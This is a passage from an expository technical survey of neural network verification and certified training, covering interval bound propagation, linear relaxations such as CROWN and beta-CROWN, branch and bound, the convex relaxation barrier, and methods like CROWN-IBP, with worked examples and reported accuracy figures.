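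The certified accuracy of 6.13% on ImageNet64 is low, but a constant classifier would get only 0.1% on 1,000 classes, and no earlier work had certified a higher accuracy on ImageNet. Certified training also greatly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 51.16% for the same architecture with standard training and 48.48% with adversarial training. De Palma's student networks have since more than doubled the certified accuracy.

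On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network was also more accurate under PGD attack than the adversarially trained networks in the same study, which reached 24.05%. This comparison favors IBP because those networks were small by the standards of adversarial training. Under a weaker 20-step attack, the best published adversarially trained network reached 47.04% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for the largest IBP network.

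For every dataset except ImageNet64, Gowal and colleagues calculated the certified figures with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. They also checked how many images the plain interval bounds could certify on the same networks. On MNIST at 0.3, the interval bounds certified 91.79% of images and the solver certified 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the interval bounds certified 44.12% and the solver certified 50.02%.

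This close agreement is surprising because IBP fails on a network with two neurons. It occurs because training leads to weights for which the intervals are nearly exact. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points in the plane, and drew the interval bounds around its true outputs as training progressed. The bounds were very loose at first but tightened later. IBP is therefore a poor verifier for most networks but a good one for networks trained with it. This does not explain why such loose bounds can be better for training than tighter ones.

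### Shorter schedules

Gowal and colleagues needed 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images to reach 32.04% certified accuracy. A run of 350 passes, with smaller batches, reached only 28.30%. Each IBP step took little compute, but ε had to be increased slowly, which made training long. In 2021, Shi and colleagues traced this to two problems. The interval bounds explode in a newly initialised network, and the numbers of active and inactive ReLUs become unbalanced.

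The size of the explosion follows from the rule for a linear layer. Suppose each neuron has n inputs, all with radius r, and the weights are random with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a normal distribution, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π), so the radius after the linear layer is about nσ√(2/π) · r. ReLU then halves it on average, because at initialisation positive and negative values are equally likely. One layer therefore multiplies the radius by about

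nσ / √(2π)

A common initialisation for ReLU networks, σ = √(2/n), keeps the size of ordinary signals stable from layer to layer but makes the factor √(n/π). For a convolutional neuron with 3 × 3 filters over 64 channels, n is 576 and the factor is about 13.5. Six such layers would widen the intervals by a factor of about six million. Ordinary signals stay stable because positive and negative contributions largely cancel, which can't happen in |W|r because none of its terms are negative.

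Shi and colleagues' first change was to initialise the weights with σ = √(2π)/n, which makes the factor equal to 1. For 576 inputs, this σ is about one-thirteenth of the usual value.

Their second change was to add batch normalisation to every layer in the body of the network, which they found reduces the imbalance among the ReLUs. One possible cause of this imbalance is that, under the IBP rules, a ReLU that is off for the whole ball outputs exactly zero and adds no width to later intervals, so turning neurons off tends to lower the certified loss. But a neuron that is off also passes on no information about the image. Batch normalisation counteracts the imbalance by moving each neuron's average input back to a controlled level.

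Shi and colleagues' third change was to add two regularisers (extra penalty terms in the loss) that apply while ε is rising, because initialisation affects only the start of training and batch normalisation rescales the intervals again. One regulariser penalises wide bounds, and the other penalises an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs.

With these changes, a network trained for 160 passes reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and one trained for 80 passes reached 17.64% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Both results exceeded the best published figures for the same architectures, which had taken hundreds or thousands of passes. The CIFAR-10 result was also nearly three points above the 32.04% of Gowal and colleagues, who trained for 20 times as many passes. Their networks had a different architecture, so the gain does not come from the training changes alone. Mao and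 colleagues' later IBP network did only slightly better at the same radius, so plain IBP has barely improved there since.

### When IBP training provably converges

None of these experiments explains when gradient descent on interval bounds must succeed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved a first result for a simplified network with one hidden layer of N ReLUs and two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1:

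f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x)

The output weights aᵣ are randomly set to 1 or −1 and never change. Training adjusts only the vectors wᵣ, which start as standard normal random numbers. For an image with label y, the margin is y · f(x), and IBP bounds it from below by using

- ReLU(wᵣ · x − ε‖wᵣ‖₁) for each neuron that raises the margin, and
- ReLU(wᵣ · x + ε‖wᵣ‖₁) for each neuron that lowers it.

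Here ‖wᵣ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Apart from its constant and scaling, the two-neuron example has the same structure, with one neuron of each kind.

The theorem makes further assumptions about the data and the training:

- Every pixel value lies between ε and 1, and no image is too close to entirely black.
- No permitted perturbations can make one training image a multiple of another.
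- Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, and ε stays fixed from the start.
- The radius ε is below a certain threshold, and the hidden layer is wide enough.

The condition on multiples is natural because this network has no bias terms. Doubling every pixel value doubles the output without changing its sign, so the network always puts an image and any positive multiple of it in the same class.

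Under these assumptions, with probability as close to 1 as desired, training reaches a state in which IBP certifies every training image. The certified loss falls exponentially with training time. A higher probability requires a lower threshold for ε and a wider network.

The proof tracks the lower bounds on the margins during training. Their rate of change depends on a matrix that compares the gradients for each pair of training images. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix stays above a positive constant, the certified loss falls exponentially. The matrix changes substantially only if many neurons switch on or off, which cannot happen while the weights stay near their starting values. In a wide network, each neuron's weights have to change only a little, so the loss can become small enough before the weights have moved too far.

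This argument fails when the radius ε is too large. The proof guarantees that the weights stay near their starting values for a time proportional to √N. However, its upper limit on the initial certified loss includes a term proportional to ε√N, and a larger initial loss takes longer to remove. Above a certain ε, the time required grows faster with N than the time guaranteed, so adding neurons no longer helps. Under the same analysis, a wide enough network always suffices for standard training, where ε is zero.

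Wang and colleagues illustrated the limit by training networks to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. With ε fixed at 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fit in their graphics card's memory. At larger radii, the error was close to 50%, no better than guessing. These failures are consistent with the theorem but do not follow from it, because it only gives conditions under which training succeeds.

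The theorem's threshold for ε is also far too small for practical use. It shrinks at least with the cube of the number of training images and with the 2.5th power of the number of pixels, so for a dataset like MNIST it is far below 1/255, a single step in pixel intensity. Gowal and colleagues successfully trained deeper networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, ten times the radius at which Wang and colleagues' wide networks failed. The architectures differ, but Gowal and colleagues' gradual increase in ε is probably a large part of the reason, because their networks failed without it. Wang and colleagues left the effect of such schedules and the extension to deeper networks as open problems.

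The guarantee also applies only to the training images. If IBP certifies all of them, the network's true robust accuracy on those images is 100%, but the theorem does not limit how many new images IBP will fail to certify.

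## Bounding a network with linear functions

Linear relaxation (LiRPA) keeps much of the information about shared inputs that interval bound propagation discards. It bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the pixel values, and the minimum of this function over a perturbation ball is easy to calculate.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Linear layers need no approximation, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. A ReLU whose input h keeps the same sign needs none either, because it outputs h throughout the ball or 0 throughout it. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs change sign within the ball, need approximation.

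Suppose h has a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains it is the triangle with these three corners. Its upper edge gives the bound

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

This line meets the ReLU at h = l and h = u and is furthest above it at h = 0, where the error is u|l|/(u + |l|). For l = −1 and u = 3, the error is 0.75.

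The triangle has two lower edges, because the output is at least 0 and also at least h. A single linear bound can use only one line, so methods choose a slope α between 0 and 1:

ReLU(h) ≥ αh

Every slope in this range is valid, since αh is at most h when h is positive and at most 0 when h is negative. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l). Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, which is

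½ · (αl² + (1 − α)u²)

The area changes linearly with α, so its minimum is at an end of α's range. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) also adapts the slope to l and u to reduce this error.

The choice of lines affects the size of the certified radius. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169 with CROWN, 26% larger than the 0.00134 they certified with Fast-Lin. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords of the curve as the two lines.

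### From the margin back to the input

Let x₀ be the image, hₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ the inputs to the ReLUs of layer k, and xₖ = ReLU(hₖ) their outputs. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, a · xₙ₋₁ + c, where a is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix and c is the difference between the corresponding biases. Backward substitution turns this function into a linear function of the pixels.

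1. Replace every unstable ReLU in the layer by a line. Use the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if its coefficient is negative. Replace stable ReLUs by h or 0, which is exact.
2. Multiply out. The margin is now bounded below by a linear function of hₙ₋₁.
3. Substitute Wₙ₋₁xₙ₋₂ + bₙ₋₁ for hₙ₋₁ and collect the terms. This gives one new coefficient for each neuron in the layer before.
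4. Repeat with the new coefficients until only pixel values remain.

The rule in step 1 works because a lower bound on the margin requires a lower bound on each term aⱼ · ReLU(hⱼ), and multiplying an upper bound by a negative number gives a lower bound. The signs must be recomputed at each layer, after step 3 has added up the contributions from all later neurons, so the same ReLU may need its upper line for one margin and its lower line for another.

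When one layer feeds several later ones, as in networks with skip connections, the algorithm adds the coefficients from each of them before it goes further back. The software from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* does this for general network structures, much as standard software computes gradients. It also has a forward mode that starts at the input and computes linear bounds for every neuron on the way to the output.

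### The bound over the ball

Backward substitution ends with a row of coefficients A and a constant C such that, for every image x in the ball,

m(x) ≥ A · x + C

The interval rule for a linear layer, with radius ε for every pixel value, gives the minimum of this function over the ball. With x⁰ as the original image,

m(x) ≥ A · x⁰ + C − ε‖A‖₁

Here ‖A‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, is the dual norm of ℓ∞, the norm that defines the ball. For a ball in another norm ℓp, Hölder's inequality gives the same formula with ‖A‖_q in place of ‖A‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For Euclidean distance, p and q are both 2.

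IBP takes absolute values at every layer, while backward substitution takes them only once, at the input. By then, positive and negative contributions from the same pixel through different neurons have already cancelled.

### The two-neuron network with linear bounds

The network's margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25

When x₁ and x₂ are each within ε = 0.5 of 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Computing the bound takes four steps.

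1. The first ReLU is always on, so it equals x₁ + x₂.
2. The second is unstable and has coefficient −1, so it needs its upper line. With l = −1 and u = 1, this is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.
3. Substituting both gives m(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75.
4. At (1, 1) this linear function equals 1.25. Its coefficients add up to 2, so its minimum over the ball is 1.25 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.25.

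The bound is positive, so it certifies the point, unlike the interval bound of −0.25. It is still 0.5 below the true minimum of 0.75. The linear function reaches its minimum at (0.5, 0.5), where x₁ − x₂ is zero and the upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU.

### Limits for the hidden neurons

The lines depend on l and u, so a program must compute these limits for every ReLU before it can bound the margin. IBP can do this with little computation. CROWN instead treats each hidden neuron as an output and runs backward substitution from it, layer by layer. For m layers of n neurons each, this takes time proportional to m²n³.

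*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes these options as settings of a single algorithm. Without any backward substitution, the algorithm is IBP. With full substitution at every layer, it is CROWN. CROWN-IBP combines the two and takes less computation than CROWN, because it uses intervals for the hidden limits and backward substitution only for the final margins. Tang also keeps the tighter of the interval and linear limits for each neuron, because linear bounds are not always tighter.

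A small network from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, can be used to show why. It has two hidden layers of two neurons:

- h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂
- g₁ = 4ReLU(h₁) − 2ReLU(h₂) and g₂ = 2ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)
- f = −2ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂)

Around the point (0, 1) with ε = 2, the interval bounds are −5 to 7 for h₁, −10 to 18 for h₂, −36 to 28 for g₁ and 0 to 32 for g₂. The resulting lower bound on the output f is −56, while its true minimum is −33.

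Backward substitution starts at g₁, which is unstable and has a negative coefficient. Its upper line is 0.4375g₁ + 15.75. Since g₂ is never negative, its ReLU has no effect. Substituting for g₁ and g₂ gives

f ≥ −1.5ReLU(h₁) + 2.75ReLU(h₂) − 31.5

In the first hidden layer, h₁ has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line, 7(h₁ + 5)/12. The coefficient of ReLU(h₂) is positive, so it needs a lower line αh₂, and the slope α is free. The result depends heavily on it:

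| Method | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 |
| Linear, slope 1 | −66 |
| Linear, slope 0 | −42 |
| Linear, best slope (about 0.08) | −40.7 |
| Exact minimum | −33 |

CROWN's rule selects slope 1 here because 18 is larger than 10, and the resulting bound is worse than the interval one. A line with slope 1 allows ReLU(h₂) to fall to −10, whereas the interval's lower bound is 0. The rule minimises the area for each neuron separately and ignores how the neuron affects the output.

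### Optimised slopes

The obvious remedy is to choose the slopes by their effect on the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent, in a method now known as α-CROWN. At each step, the program computes the bound and its gradient with respect to every α, changes the slopes to raise the bound, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. Any slopes in this range give a sound bound, so the program can stop after a few steps, even if the slopes are not yet optimal.

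Before this, verifiers usually got tight bounds by keeping both lower edges of each triangle and passing the whole problem to a linear-programming (LP) solver. Xu and colleagues note that, for fixed limits l and u, the best slopes give the same result as the solver. So in the example, no linear program built from the same limits could give a better bound than −40.7.

Optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than an LP solver, because they can also improve the limits l and u of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron's limits come from its own backward substitution, which has its own free slopes. Tighter limits make the triangles in later layers smaller, while an LP solver has to work with triangles fixed in advance. Giving every hidden neuron its own set of slopes requires a very large number of variables. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this number by letting neurons in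 the same layer share slopes. The whole computation runs as matrix operations on a graphics processor, which LP solvers cannot use well.

Marzari and colleagues tighten the hidden limits by estimating them from random samples in the ball. They report radii up to 3.62 times as large as those of worst-case methods. But sampled limits can miss extreme values, so the result holds only with a stated confidence of at least 99% and is not a certificate in the sense used for the other methods.

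### Branch and bound

In the two-neuron network, no choice of slope can improve the bound of 0.25, because the unstable ReLU uses its upper line. Splitting the problem at this ReLU removes the approximation. The ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ in one half of the ball and zero in the other, so the margin is linear in each half. These are the two cases behind the true minimum, and minimising either linear function over the full ball gives exactly 0.75. The same steps work for any radius up to 1:

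| Method | Bound at ε = 0.5 | Bound for any ε up to 1 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.25 | 1.75 − 4ε | 0.4375 |
| Linear bound | 0.25 | 1.75 − 3ε | 0.583 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.75 | 1.75 − 2ε | 0.875 |

Branch and bound repeats such splits until it has an answer.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the property is proved.
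2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the ball into a piece where its input is at least zero and a piece where it is at most zero.
3. Bound the margin on each piece. Set aside any piece with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining pieces again, and stop if a search finds an image that violates the property.

The property is proved once no pieces remain. If the program stops early, the smallest bound over the current pieces is still a valid lower bound for the whole ball, so the method also works as an incomplete verifier.

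With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ pieces, so it matters which ReLU the program splits first. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Another, filtered smart branching (FSB), computes actual bounds for BaBSR's most promising candidates before choosing one. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 100 robustness questions for a CIFAR-10 network, FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000.

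### Split constraints

Linear bounds alone do not make branch and bound complete. In the two-neuron network, each half's minimum over the full ball happened to lie in that half. Suppose another margin has the linear lower bound x₂ − x₁ + 0.5 in the half where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The bound is at least 0.5 everywhere in that half, but CROWN minimises it over the full ball and gets −0.5 at (1.5, 0.5), which is in the other half. If no unstable ReLUs remain, the program has nothing left to split and cannot prove the property. Xu and colleagues pointed out this problem and used an LP solver where needed.

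Wang and colleagues removed the need for a solver. Their method, β-CROWN, adds a penalty term to the function before minimising it. In a piece where h ≤ 0, the term βh is never positive for any β ≥ 0, so adding it can only lower the function there. The minimum of the new function over the full ball is therefore still a valid lower bound for the piece. In the example, the new function is

x₂ − x₁ + 0.5 + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5

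Its minimum over the ball is 0.5 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −0.5. With β = 0.75 it is 0.25, which proves the property, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, the exact minimum over the half. With β = 3 it is −1.5, which is still sound but too loose to prove the property. For a piece where h ≥ 0, the program subtracts βh instead.

In a deep network, β-CROWN adds these terms when backward substitution reaches the layer of the split ReLU, then propagates them towards the input with the other coefficients. It optimises α and β together by gradient ascent. For fixed limits l and u, the best α and β give the same bound as an LP solver that includes the split constraints.

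The program can use the same terms to detect contradictory splits. For example, no image can satisfy both x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ − 0.2 ≥ 0. Subtracting β times each left-hand side from the margin adds 0.2β, so the bound grows without limit as β rises, and the program can discard the empty piece. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these terms is sound and complete.

It also helps that each bound takes little computation, because the verifier can examine more branches in the same time. In a CIFAR-10 test on one network, an LP-based verifier with the BaBSR rule examined about 1,000 branches per question and left 36% of the questions undecided after an hour. With the same rule, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches and left 6% undecided.

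*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the leading neural network verifiers as combining LiRPA with branch and bound. Certified training usually uses this combination only after training, to compute the final certified accuracy, because a single difficult image can require thousands of bounds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Without splitting, bounds of this kind can only be tightened up to a limit. Salman and colleagues studied all methods that relax each neuron separately, using only the range of its input. For a ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the full triangle. The best possible result therefore comes from computing the tightest l and u for every neuron with linear programs and then solving the final linear program exactly. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, and they proved that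 it also applies to verifiers that work with the dual of the problem. Optimised slopes can approach the barrier but not pass it. In the two-neuron network, the barrier is 0.25, although the true minimum is 0.75.

To see how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best possible relaxation for a range of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared it with Wong and Kolter's fast linear bound from 2018 and with an exact solver limited to one hour. The table gives some of their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with error rates converted to percentages of test images. The last column gives the percentage for which the solver found no counterexample.

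| Training | Radius | Fast linear bound | Best relaxation | Proved by exact solver | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.82% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, even the best relaxation certifies 27 percentage points fewer images than the exact solver. These images are robust, so the gap is due entirely to the relaxation. For the network trained on linear bounds, the gap is under three points. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not hinder certified training, which can produce networks on which relaxations are accurate.

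They also searched for the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. Some of that gap may come from attacks that PGD missed.

### Ways past the barrier

The barrier depends on treating each ReLU as a function of one number, h. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation of single neurons, which also takes account of the inputs from which h is computed. The two-neuron network shows the effect. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.5 in the ball,

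ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ − 0.5

With this inequality in place of the triangle's upper line, the margin is at least x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − 0.5) − 0.25 = x₂ + 0.25. The minimum of this bound over the ball is 0.75, which is the exact value, obtained without a split. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but that rules out some of the false combinations a relaxation allows. GCP-CROWN, one of the verifiers that Marzari and colleagues compare their method with, adds cutting planes to bound propagation.

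Multi-neuron relaxations use inequalities that link several ReLUs. Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, and the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which allows a total of 3. But the two inputs cannot both equal 2, because that would require x₁ = 2. The joint inequality

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1

holds at all four corners of the square. It therefore holds everywhere in the square, because the left side is convex and the right side is linear. It limits the total to 2, which is the true maximum. The difficulty is that a large network has a huge number of possible groups of neurons, and joint inequalities take more work to find and use.

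Branching overcomes the barrier by removing unstable ReLUs instead of describing them more precisely. Wang and colleagues compared it with PRIMA, a strong multi-neuron verifier, on 1,000 images per network. The table shows the percentage of images certified, and its last column gives an upper limit on that percentage, obtained from PGD attacks.

| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN with branching | Upper limit |
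|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 neurons | 18.2% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Both approaches certify many images that single-neuron bounds miss, except on the ResNet, where CROWN left little room for improvement. Branching did at least as well as PRIMA on every network, usually in similar or less time. It left about half a percent of the images undecided on the small convolutional network. On the fully connected network, 20% remained undecided, even though Wang and colleagues also used an exact solver there to tighten some of the bounds on hidden neurons.

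## Training on linear bounds from 2018 to auto_LiRPA

Linear bounds certify many images that interval bounds do not, so they are an obvious basis for a certified loss, but they are difficult to calculate for every image at every training step. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) showed how to do this for deep networks, including convolutional ones. The most similar method at the time worked only on fully connected networks with two layers.

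### A linear program and its dual

Wong and Kolter start from the full triangle around each unstable ReLU. The smallest margin that these triangles allow is the solution of a linear program, which minimises f_y − fᵢ subject to the following conditions:

- Every pixel value stays within ε of its original value.
- Every linear layer and every stable ReLU works as usual.
- Every unstable ReLU has an input and an output that together lie inside its triangle.

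The program has about as many variables as the network has neurons. Training would require solving one such program for each wrong class of each image, and solving them again as the weights change.

Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid solving the linear program. Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a dual that maximises another, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a value no higher than the original minimum. One such point is therefore enough for a sound lower bound on the margin, even if it is not optimal.

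They proved that the valid points of the dual can be written as a network that runs backwards. This network starts with the margin's coefficients at the output and multiplies them by each weight matrix in turn. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies a negative coefficient by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge, and a positive coefficient by any number α between 0 and 1. This is the same calculation as backward substitution, and the α values, which are the dual's free variables, are the slopes of the lower lines.

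Wong and Kolter fixed all these slopes at α = u/(u − l) instead of optimising them. This makes the upper and lower lines parallel. Each coefficient is then multiplied by the same number whatever its sign, so a single set of matrix products gives both the lower and upper limits for a whole layer of hidden neurons. Fast-Lin uses the same slope and gives the same bound.

The fixed slope is convenient but can be far from the best. In the example with two hidden layers, the lower line for h₂ gave a bound of −42 with slope 0 and −66 with slope 1. The fixed slope in that example is 18/28, or about 0.64, which gives a bound of −56.2 with the same hidden limits.

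The whole calculation, including the hidden limits, is differentiable, so these lower limits can replace the interval limits in the certified loss.

### Results and cost of the first method

The table gives the results for Wong and Kolter's network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

| Dataset and radius | Natural | Under PGD | Certified |
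|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 79.62% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

The text of the paper gives a slightly lower certified accuracy for SVHN, 57.91%. With standard training, the MNIST network reached 98.93% natural accuracy but only 18.32% under PGD, and the linear bounds certified none of its images. Wong and Kolter knew of only one other provable result for MNIST, an accuracy of 65%.

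As with IBP, training made the bounds tighter. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for the trained MNIST network and found that their quick bound was extremely close to the solution, partly because few ReLUs remained unstable. In the third layer, about 90% of the neurons were always off. Many filters were sparse and some were all zeros, so the network used only part of its capacity.

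Wong and Kolter also considered plain interval bounds but concluded that they were of no particular use for robust classification. For one output of a network with random weights, the true range was 1.81 to 1.85, while the interval bounds were −11.68 to 13.47. Their conclusion was fair for random weights, but within a year Gowal and colleagues had shown that training can make the intervals much tighter.

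The main obstacle was computing time. Training the MNIST network for 100 passes over the data took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as standard training. To compute the bounds on the hidden units exactly, the program has to send one vector through the network for every input value and another for every unstable ReLU. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 vectors for the input alone.

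### Estimating the bound with random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced this number to a constant. The expensive part of the bound is ‖A‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's coefficients. They estimate it with random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, which has two useful properties:

1. If R₁, R₂, … are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the sum ΣAⱼRⱼ has the same distribution as ‖A‖₁ times a single one.
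2. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers have an absolute value below 1.

The median of |ΣAⱼRⱼ| over many random draws is therefore close to ‖A‖₁. The program can compute the sums by sending the random vectors through the network's linear approximation, without computing the coefficients A. A similar estimate covers the terms for unstable ReLUs. Most experiments used 50 random vectors, but ten gave similar test results on MNIST. With ten, each pass through the data took less than a minute and used under 700 MB of memory.

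The estimated bound is not sound, because an estimate of ‖A‖₁ can fall below the true value and make the margin's lower limit too high. This is acceptable during training, where a slightly wrong loss does no lasting harm. Wong and colleagues computed the bounds exactly when they measured certified accuracy. On their small MNIST network, training with projections lowered certified accuracy from 95.52% to 95.01%.

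They also extended the method to networks with skip connections by deriving a dual for each type of operation and combining the duals automatically. Their largest CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet, had about 107,000 hidden units and took 28 minutes per pass through the data. It reached a certified accuracy of 53.89% at 2/255 and 21.78% at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues later used these figures as the best earlier results.

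At 8/255, certified training greatly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, and the ResNet classified only 28.67% of them correctly. Larger networks did not reliably do better. A plain convolutional network certified 20.75% of images when small, but 16.57% with ten times as many hidden units. Wong and colleagues attributed this to the certified loss, which penalises the coefficients so strongly that many weights become zero.

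To use more capacity, they trained cascades, in which each further network handles only the images that the earlier ones cannot certify. At 2/255, a cascade of ResNets raised the share of certified images from 53.89% to 63.59%, while natural accuracy fell from 68.28% to 64.07%. The higher share does not guarantee that the cascade's answers on those images will stay the same under attack, because a certificate from the first network covers only that network's answers around the original image. An attacker's version of the image may fail the first network's certification test, and the cascade would then pass it to another network, which may give a different answer.

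### CROWN-IBP

In 2019, training on linear bounds was slow and did poorly at large radii. Interval bounds were fast but so loose at the start that training often failed. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which combines the two.

1. IBP runs forward through the network and gives limits for every hidden neuron, as well as a lower limit m̲_IBP for each margin.
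2. The hidden limits fix the lines for the unstable ReLUs, with CROWN's choice of slope.
3. A single backward substitution from the margins gives a second lower limit, m̲_lin.
4. The loss uses a weighted average of the two, (1 − β) · m̲_IBP + β · m̲_lin.

Both limits are sound, so any weighted average of them is also sound. The method needs much less computation than CROWN because a hidden layer can have thousands of neurons, while CIFAR-10 has only nine margins.

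The weight β (unrelated to the β in β-CROWN) normally falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training begins on linear bounds and ends on interval bounds. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.5, the interval bound is −0.25 and the linear bound is 0.25, so the certified loss would be about 0.58 with β = 1, 0.69 with β = 0.5 and 0.83 with β = 0.

Zhang and colleagues finished training with interval bounds because they had found that linear bounds did badly at large radii. When they trained on MNIST with Wong and colleagues' method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank slightly once ε passed about 0.2, while the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error stayed low. The difference between the linear and interval lower limits also shrank almost to zero during training, so switching to intervals lost little tightness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear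 bounds had previously done better than intervals, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout.

They trained IBP and CROWN-IBP on Gowal and colleagues' largest architecture, with three settings for the weight of the natural loss. The table shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy for each method.

| Dataset and radius | IBP natural | IBP certified | CROWN-IBP natural | CROWN-IBP certified |
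|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.88% | 91.53% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 97.26% | 85.20% | 97.83% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.78% | 44.81% | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.03% | 21.88% | 33.94% | 23.20% |

CROWN-IBP improved both natural and certified accuracy in every row, with by far the largest gains at ε = 2/255. There it matched the certified accuracy of Wong and colleagues' ResNet and had about three points more natural accuracy. It was also more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues trained smaller networks with different schedules, IBP without a natural loss failed to converge on some of them when ε rose quickly.

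The IBP baseline at 8/255 is lower than Gowal and colleagues' best-known CIFAR-10 result, 31.56% certified with interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues, who included Gowal, explain that the earlier figure required adding a PGD adversarial loss during training. Without that loss, the interval bounds certified only 26.48%.

### Bounds for any network

Until 2020, researchers usually had to derive and program linear bounds by hand for each new type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* introduced auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes these bounds automatically for PyTorch models. The library represents a model as a computational graph, in which each node is an input, a set of weights, or an operation such as a ReLU or a matrix product.

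The library has two rules for each type of operation. The forward rule takes linear bounds on the operation's inputs and returns linear bounds on its output. The backward rule carries out one step of backward substitution. Because the rules apply to one operation at a time, they work for any graph built from supported operations.

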